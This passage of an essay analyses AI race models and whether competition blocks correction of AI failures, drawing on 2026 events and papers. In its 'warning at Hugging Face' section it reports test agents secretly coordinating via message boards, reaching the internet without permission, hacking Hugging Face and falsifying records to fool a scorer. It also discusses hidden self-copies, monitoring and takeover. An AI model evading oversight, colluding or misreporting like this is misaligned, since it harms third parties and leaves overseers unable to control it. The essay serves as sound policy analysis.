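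Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which they think requires a very rapid leap in capability. In a slow takeoff, other states could keep up, so there would be less to gain by winning the race. But restraint would also be harder to verify. They think inspectors could recognise a project to build superintelligence, whereas military and civilian uses of ordinary AI are almost impossible to tell apart.

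*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, which pushes alignment down to the minimum that still works. It reaches this result by assuming that states care more about relative capability than about safety, because defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. That assumption may well describe how some leaders think, but it doesn't show that they are right about their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares such states to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and other cities' hurry is no evidence either way.

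*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gets several outcomes from one model. If two states are almost level and fear defeat more than disaster, both race. If they fear disaster enough, both pause, although in some cases each pauses only if it trusts the other. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind carries on because this is its best chance to overtake.

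Racing can be a mistake even against a rival who does not intend to stop. In one of Grace's examples, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. A side that put all its effort into safety would give up its 50% chance of winning, but this is still its best choice because it makes the rival's victory much safer. The example depends on the rival using the other side's safety research, which is more plausible if the methods are published than if they are developed in secret military projects.

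### Races without a finish line

In most of these models, the race has a winner, which suits a fast takeoff better than a slow one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead model two companies that earn profits continuously, watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

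If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either can happen. For example, suppose that racing raises both companies' profits by 20% a year, safety research advances at half their top speed, and the risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety research. Both would then earn more by pacing if the risk of disaster exceeded 10% a year. Even at 2% a year, companies that raced for 30 years would have about a 45% chance of disaster.

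Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, so executives who also valued their own lives should slow down sooner. In their model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder because a company that hides its new systems until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't capture this benefit of openness because its teams choose once and never respond to one another.

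Other recent models are less hopeful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), smaller disasters don't deter two rivals from racing because the winner still takes everything, but sharing the prize reduces the pressure to be first. Both results are more worrying for a race with one large prize than for a slow takeoff in which several companies keep making money.

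### How people play

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race online in pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But the winner could have a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

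The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and it carried a risk of only about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group.

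Exploratory analysis suggested that people responded to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

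Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk. People might be more careful if a mistake could ruin both players, or less careful if they thought the other player would cause the disaster anyway. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did.

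### Where the chance of disaster comes from

All of these models take the risk of disaster as an input and do not explain why AI would cause one. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, Grace uses 50% as an illustration, and Fudenberg and Koh allow any rate. Roussel and colleagues give racing a 15% risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. By their account, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Such surveys are evidence of what researchers believe, so the 15% is still an assumption.

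Racing leads developers to give up precautions that would have reduced an existing risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the chance of disaster with no precautions were 1%, even the most intense race couldn't raise it above 1%. Most of the models also assume that any developer who accepts the delay can achieve total safety, which is an optimistic version of the assumption that alignment is moderately hard.

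The models also generally treat a disaster as the end of the game, so the players can't notice a failure, repair it and carry on. This means the models support premise 3 of the catastrophe argument, that competition leads people to skimp on safety, but assume premises 4 and 5.

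## Whether a slow takeoff leaves time to correct course

In the race models, a disaster ends the game. In a slow takeoff, people would probably see smaller failures first and have years to act on them, so the argument needs premise 4, that people do not correct the failures in time. A company that skimped on safety for a year and then stopped skimping might do no lasting harm. For the argument to hold, competition must also keep people from responding once they have evidence of the failures.

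To correct course, someone has to notice the problem, enough people have to agree on what it means, and those with the power to act have to do so before the damage becomes permanent. A slow takeoff gives people more time, but competition could delay any of these steps.

### How competition could block a response

Companies and countries may each wait for the others to slow down first. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints their complaint that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a joint slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

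Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits a stag hunt just as well. People who want to slow down together may not want to cheat once the others have slowed. If so, companies mainly need good evidence of what their rivals are doing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties for cheating.

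Reversal also becomes harder as people come to depend on AI. Christiano warned that reducing society's dependence on unreliable machines might take a large and costly effort. Some of that dependence is financial, and it starts long before AI runs anything essential. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. It would owe more than $400 billion even if it stopped training new models. Because it could still use the computers to serve customers with existing models, the commitments discourage a halt in sales more than a halt in training. A monopoly with the same debts would also face this pressure, but a company with rivals has more reason to take on such debts early.

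Christiano describes another obstacle in *What failure looks like*. He thinks people may not pay for expensive precautions until they have had a clear *warning shot*, a visible AI failure that falls short of catastrophe and could prompt a correction. But if developers are good at fixing small failures, medium-sized ones may never happen, and the next visible failure could be too big to recover from.

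Whether a slow takeoff leaves time to correct course depends on whether fixes remove the causes of problems or only the symptoms. When a fix removes the cause, there are fewer warnings because accidents have been prevented. A fix that removes only the symptom leaves people in danger without a warning. Competition favours the quicker fix, which will often be the one that removes only the symptom.

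### Why leaders might respond anyway

The opposing case begins with how few people would have to agree to a slowdown. Shulman argued that a handful of governments could force one, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders when it was needed. The number of companies is also small. In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI in a post that they had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and could slow down without anyone's permission. He added in the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints, that they already had good commercial reasons to do so, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and because customers dislike unpredictable models.

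Sacks was right that each company controls its own schedule. But the two companies had more competition at the front than he suggested, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An agreement between competitors to hold back products can also break antitrust law, as Critch suggested when he explained why his automated companies never reach one. Three lawyers took this risk seriously enough to publish advice on it in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

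Governments can act quickly when they want to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. This is good evidence that the US government can hold back a leading model, even under an administration that mostly opposes AI regulation.

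It also provoked a backlash on competitive grounds. Sacks warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the strategy of staying ahead of China. A month earlier, industry figures had talked the president out of another measure, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

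Leaders have as strong a reason as anyone to avoid being killed by AI, but it will make them cautious only if they believe AI might kill them. Hubinger, of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more afraid of losing to China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A leader who thinks this way may speed up AI development to survive.

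### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Shulman compared leaders facing AI to nuclear powers that want to survive, while Garfinkel drew a comparison with climate change. These comparisons suit different kinds of catastrophe.

A nuclear war could kill the leaders who started it within hours, and only a few governments could start a large one. Those governments have come through several false alarms and close calls without a nuclear war, which suggests that people pull back when they can see the danger. Leaders who could see an AI takeover coming would be in much the same position.

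But nuclear history is encouraging only about the use of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them, because each thought it safer to have them than to face an armed rival without them. If the dangerous step with AI is building it or coming to rely on it, leaders would have to hold back at the stage where the nuclear powers did not. Holding back could also be harder with AI because a dangerous system might be making its owner rich, whereas a stockpiled nuclear weapon earns nothing.

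Climate change is closer to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there is no particular day on which it becomes intolerable. AI has the advantage that far fewer countries would need to agree. However, a late response to climate change still prevents some damage, which would not be true of a response to AI after a permanent loss of control.

In a slow takeoff, the danger could resemble climate change for years and nuclear war only near the end. By the time leaders could see that they were in danger themselves, their armies and economies might depend on the systems they wanted to shut down. Shulman's comparison is therefore most reassuring if the danger becomes obvious while people are still in charge, which could happen after a good warning shot.

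### The warning at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described the break-in as a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

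According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The staff who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had set up another, and on 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

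On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alarm went off on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sign, and two days later the company announced that its agents were responsible.

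The repair in early July is a small example of what Christiano feared, because it removed the visible sign of the trouble but left the agents just as inclined to cause it. But OpenAI also says it had patched the vast majority of the ways it had seen models cheat on their tasks, and a medium-sized warning still came. There were also many small warnings, since METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

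It is hard to tell how much competition delayed the discovery. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI may have left the monitors off to save time or money, or because nobody thought a test needed them.

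In response to the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It moved staff to safety work and began to require monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alarms, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the view that a company in a race can't slow down at all. But it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after announcing the incident.

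Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, doubts that the next warning will be so clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions, but only to fool an automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried. She also expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

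If Cotra is right, a longer takeoff may not produce more useful evidence. New evidence would come in while the systems were clumsy, then stop as they learned to hide their mistakes. This is a more serious problem for the hopeful view than slow politics, because governments can't respond to a failure that nobody has seen.

### From warnings to rules

The table shows some of the public responses in the months after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

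| Response | Date in 2026 | Weeks after the announcement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | 1 | Nobody |
| OpenAI publishes its new monitoring rules | 26 August | 5 | OpenAI |
| Amodei's first call for a slowdown | 12 September | 8 | Nobody |
| AI and chip companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 29 September | 10 | Nobody |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 17 | A court |
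| Amodei's proposals for legislation | 30 November | 19 | Nobody, unless Congress adopts them |

The incident was only one cause. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), also gave the speed of recent progress as a reason to slow down, and thought that commercial incentives could make the risks worse.

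Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out shortly afterwards that none of the companies had named a model it would delay.

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and barred each new model from helping to develop the next one for 14 days. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had dropped its pledge to pause in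 February, so a firm's willingness to slow down can change within a year in either direction.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six months to a year. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead by waiting six weeks. Amodei's company waited that long without a promise that anyone else would, but one short delay is weak evidence that a company could withstand several long ones.

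In the November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists what he wanted Congress to consider:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
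- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of an employee.
- A powerful new model could not help to build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making more capable models.

Although Amodei is a leading advocate of slowing down, he still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

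Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses making small custom models could not. Vice President JD Vance had already said that AI companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had the opposite complaint and wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

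Little of this opposition is about losing a race. Sacks and Vance distrust the companies' motives, and Casar thinks their proposals are too weak. Sacks has a point about small firms, which lawmakers could address by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones anyone can download and modify. VandeHei and Allen also say that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

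### What the states have done

Some American states had started earlier. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, six months before the break-in. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, a requirement that begins in 2028.

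These laws are evidence that governments can act before a disaster and while companies are racing. They are also fairly mild. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Faster reporting would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI told the public two days after its alarm. The audits in Illinois are more promising, since an auditor might have asked why the monitors were off.

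Companies don't always welcome such audits. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the administration's lobbying to block most state regulation of AI. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes any broad federal ban on state laws.

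California's lawsuit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. The state took about four months to file, and a judgment will take longer. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to secure their tests as carefully as their products. But courts act after the harm is done, so lawsuits can correct a company's behaviour only while its failures are survivable.

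Federal law could change in 2027. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says they will have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 seats in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need votes from four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would require votes from 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

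Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, so voters are not the main obstacle. In Christiano's gloomier story, people can't agree on whether anything is wrong. In the United States in late 2026, most people do agree, but one elected official can still block most of what they want.

### The United States and China

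Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent had said days earlier that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Sacks also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Both were responding to an American businessman whose own president had turned him down, so their replies are weak evidence of how China would answer an American government that offered to slow down too. The replies do suggest that China would suspect a trick, as Vance did.

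The American lead gives the United States some room to slow down first. If Amodei's waiting period delayed every new American model by its full length and did not affect Chinese developers, a six-month lead would last about two generations of models with a 90-day wait, and a 12-month lead would last about six with a 60-day wait. The lead could shrink more slowly than this, because people could keep developing the next model during the wait without using the new one. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy.

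The room to slow down disappears if China can steal the models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, and he expects bipartisan support for requiring companies to prevent this. Better security would help with both the race and a slowdown, because a company that can keep its lead has less to fear from pausing.

Wiblin also thinks that tighter controls on chip exports would strengthen America's hand in negotiating a treaty. But they could also convince China that the Global Times was right about the purpose of a slowdown. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. Both governments might find it easier to accept an offer from a third country, but each would still need a way to check that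 the other was keeping the pact.

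## Which premise the conclusion depends on

If a global pact stopped companies and countries from competing over AI, the remaining danger would depend on which argument for catastrophe was right. Each argument relies more on some of the five premises than on others, and the easiest way to find out which is to remove the premises one at a time.

### Taking away one premise at a time

Without competition, Christiano's argument loses part of its explanation for why people keep using flawed systems after they have seen the flaws. But the systems would still be flawed, since a single worldwide developer could train advisers that tell investors what they want to hear, and might not notice. Much less of Critch's argument would remain, because no board would need to cancel its meetings with the chief executive to keep up with other boards, and a Flash War needs two sides. Only one of Hendrycks's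 routes to disaster would remain, because a pact among owners wouldn't stop escaped AI systems from competing with one another.

Without competition, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would also be weaker. They expect careless companies to lose out to careful ones, which can't happen if customers have nowhere else to go. Regulators alone would then have to make companies careful.

If alignment were easy and took few resources, most of Christiano's argument would no longer hold. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a cautious AI company, explains that rivalry would then do little harm, because rivals would use such a method if the leading company gave it to them. A company that was racing hard would reject a method that took a lot of resources. Hendrycks's argument assumes that altruism is a competitive disadvantage, so little of it would remain if altruism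 were not. Critch thinks his argument would survive, and part of it would, because a Flash War can start even with obedient weapons.

All of the arguments depend on the premise that people will not correct failures in time, because a catastrophe is by definition permanent. The disagreement is about that premise. One commenter on Adamczewski's post expected people to cope, but admitted that this was based mostly on a general faith in humanity and that nobody had a good account of how they would.

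In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, point to a track record instead. They argue that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong, and that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. They see no sharp line between AI too weak to resist control and AI that could destroy humanity. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see problems and correct them.

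Carlsmith points out that an AI with the wrong aims might work against the people who come to deal with it, which a crashed plane or a melted reactor doesn't do. This makes the safety record of planes weaker evidence about AI. The record of AI models themselves is better evidence, although the early ones could not have resisted.

People could also recover if AI systems never held enough power to make a loss permanent. Carlsmith notes that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee such power, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. When Christiano gave his talk on takeover, he thought people would probably be fine even if every deep-learning system turned on them at once, but he didn't expect this to last. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take over, and people are safe because they waited to let this become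 possible until they were confident that the systems wouldn't try.

All of the arguments therefore need premise 4, about correction, and premise 5, about power. Critch's argument and most of Hendrycks's also need competition, while Christiano's depends more on imperfect alignment. But competition can also affect the other premises. For example, a country that fears its rivals may put AI in charge of its weapons sooner, which makes premise 5 more likely to hold.

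### What a longer lead is worth

A simple model shows how the premises interact. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A company leads the field and has a new system that needs some extra months of alignment work before it is safe. Nobody knows how many, but every value from 0 to 24 is equally likely. The company can afford to wait L months and then deploys the system whether or not the work is finished. If L is no more than 24:

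chance that deployment is unsafe = 1 − L ÷ 24

chance of catastrophe = chance that deployment is unsafe × chance that nobody corrects it in time

The table compares a company that has 3 months to spare with one that has 18. It also includes a case where alignment is easy and one where it is very hard.

| Extra work alignment needs | Months the leader can afford | Chance that deployment is unsafe | Chance of catastrophe if 20% of unsafe deployments go uncorrected | Chance of catastrophe if 2% do |
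|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 months | 3 or 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 to 24 months | 3 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 1.75% |
| 0 to 24 months | 18 | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Over 36 months | 3 or 18 | 100% | 20% | 2% |

In the two middle rows, the longer lead makes catastrophe 3.5 times less likely. In the top and bottom rows it makes no difference, because either both companies finish the work or neither does. Competition changes the result only when a company with close rivals has too little time to finish the work but would have enough without them, so it matters most when alignment is moderately hard.

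Correcting failures can matter as much as the length of a company's lead. Cutting the share of failures that go uncorrected from 20% to 2% makes catastrophe ten times less likely, however long the lead. A company with a three-month lead in a world that is good at correcting failures runs a lower risk than one with an 18-month lead in a world that is bad at it.

Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is should expect competition to matter less than the middle rows suggest. If the easy, moderate and very hard cases are equally likely, and 20% of unsafe deployments go uncorrected, extending the lead from 3 months to 18 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12.5% to about 8.3%, a reduction of only a third.

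The model treats the length of a company's lead and the chance of correcting a failure as unrelated, which is probably wrong. Rivals who leave a company only three months to finish its safety work may also discourage it from withdrawing a faulty system later. If 20% of failures went uncorrected with a 3-month lead and 2% with an 18-month lead, the chance of catastrophe would be 17.5% with the shorter lead and 0.5% with the longer one, a 35-fold difference.

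The model also assumes that the company waits as long as it can before releasing a system. A company without rivals might still release one early to make money, so ending competition would not guarantee the longer wait.

### Estimates that depend on lead time and effort

The AI2040 roadmap covers a situation much like the one in the model. A responsible company leads, its rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months, and its leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Even so, the roadmap's summary describes takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome". The roadmap describes itself as a very rough draft and says companies will probably behave much less reasonably than it recommends.

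The roadmap is more pessimistic than the illustrative model. In the model, a lead of 12 months makes deployment unsafe half the time, so the chance of catastrophe would be only 50% even if nobody corrected any failures. With a lead of one month, deployment is unsafe about 96% of the time, and more than half of those failures would have to go uncorrected for catastrophe to be more likely than not. If "most likely" means a chance above 50%, the roadmap must assume that alignment takes longer than it does in the model, or that failures are much harder to correct.

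The roadmap also advises the company to use most of its lead for a pause once AI can automate research into AI and its safety, because a month then produces more safety work than it would earlier. Slowing down could lose the company almost none of its lead if Chinese developers were advancing mainly by using leaked American models, since they would slow down too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes what might happen with far more time. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Under the plan, the United States and China track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips, put them in data centres that both sides can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and plan to spend roughly ten years using those systems to solve alignment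 and other problems.

In the illustrative model, that would be a lead of about 120 months, enough for many of the very hard cases, where neither 3 months nor 18 made any difference. An international agreement could therefore help even if alignment were too hard to solve within any one company's lead.

The time is limited, though. Astral Codex Ten warns that the agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have, and cites the project's estimate that a country could use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build dangerous military AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make it easier to train such systems in secret.

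Plan A gives no estimate of the remaining risk, so we can't use it to judge how much the extra years are worth. The two plans also differ in more than time, since the roadmap assumes one responsible company, whereas Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. If Plan A went better, the government's good decisions might explain as much of the improvement as the absence of a race.

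EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* gives figures, but it varies the effort put into safety rather than the lead. EleutherAI divides the AI work used to build new AI into two kinds. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct later systems, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative successors by accident.

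In the central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the central estimate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems about six times as fast | Just under 10% |
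| Accidents produce about half as many uncooperative systems | Just under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems | About 1.5% |

The central estimate gives neither kind of AI an advantage in spreading, so the bad result doesn't require the advantage that Hendrycks expects selfish systems to have. The model also has no competing companies, so competition would affect the result only by changing the assumptions, for instance if it led developers to spend less on monitoring.

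EleutherAI acknowledges that the evidence for several of the most important numbers is weak. The model also keeps safety policy fixed, so nobody responds to worsening results by spending more on safety. This leaves out much of what people who reject premise 4 rely on, and it could make the forecast too pessimistic.

All of these estimates are judgments about what would follow from certain assumptions. Nobody can measure how often a longer lead prevents catastrophe, because that would require many comparable takeoffs. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* is unusually explicit that its argument depends on assumptions. It assumes that companies race forward and take only the most basic precautions against takeover, and it presents these assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not a forecast. Its author has found that conversations about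 the probability of takeover often turn to how people would respond to warning signs.

### Whether any evidence could refute the argument

Barnett and colleagues argue that no evidence could refute the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to develop alien aims and eventually kill everyone, and they say that current models' good behaviour reveals little about the models' real aims. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would let someone suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, and that nobody should take such a suspicion seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

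A similar charge applies to the argument from competition. When fast takeoff came to seem less likely, some writers argued from competition instead and still concluded that catastrophe was a serious danger. A critic can fairly ask whether they would have found another reason if competition had also looked harmless. Adamczewski noted in 2019 that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that the harms from competition were rarely large enough to threaten humanity's whole future.

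The argument can also become too flexible about evidence. If AI misbehaves, that is evidence of misalignment. If developers fix the problem, they may have removed only the symptom, and if nothing goes wrong, the systems may be hiding something. Each of these is possible, but someone who counts all three outcomes as support for the argument is no longer testing it.

Carlsmith rejects the idea that the argument changed in this way. He never regarded a sudden takeoff as essential, and thinks the main worry has stayed much the same. This defends his own argument well, but Bostrom's less well, because Bostrom's did depend on a sudden jump. Carlsmith also chose the year 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were true.

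A better reply is that the two versions predict different things in the years before a catastrophe.

| | If fast takeoff is the problem | If competition is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Few serious ones before it is too late | Many over several years, with partial repairs |
| The leading developers | One may suddenly pull far ahead | Several stay close together |
| Known safety methods | Developers run out of time to find or test them | Developers have them but skip the costly ones |
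| An agreement to slow down | Little help once the jump has begun | A great deal of help, even late on |

Barnett and colleagues' point about gradual improvement therefore counts mainly against the fast version. In the competition version, people will have years to notice and repair failures but won't make full use of them. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is some evidence against that claim too, because OpenAI faced serious rivals for much of the period.

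The two versions are partly connected. Another commenter on Adamczewski's post observed that arms races depend on people expecting progress to be sudden enough that moving first gives them an advantage. Leaders might race because they believe in a fast takeoff, even if a slow one is under way. If so, racing should ease as they become convinced that progress is gradual and that a small lead won't be decisive.

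Christiano made a prediction that researchers can check much earlier. He thought that if the problems he described are real, there was a very good chance that researchers would see fairly compelling demonstrations of them in the laboratory beforehand. He also thought AI would very likely do some strange things in ordinary use, such as disabling a server, but said he would be surprised if the warnings included AI taking over a whole country. If systems became far more capable and careful experiments still found no sign of these problems, his case would be considerably weaker.

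EleutherAI's simulations suggest how informative such evidence might be. The uncooperative share stayed at a safe level in 35% of the simulated futures. At the point where AI contributes as much as people do to building new AI, the chance of a safe outcome was 60% if monitors were catching no more misbehaviour than they do today, and 29% if they were catching more. Once AI contributed five times as much as people, the chances were 79% and 22%.

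The argument can be tested even though it can't be completely disproved. Good results could never prove that AI was safe, because every safe future had a dangerous one that looked almost identical. But evidence that raises the chance of a safe outcome from 35% to 79% should change people's minds, at least if they trust the model.

### What would count against the competition version

The argument from competition would look much weaker if several of these things happened over the next few years:

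- Developers that spend more on safety keep pace with their rivals through several generations of models, even without rules that force the others to spend as much.
- Developers take the same precautions whether their closest rival is one month behind or a year behind.
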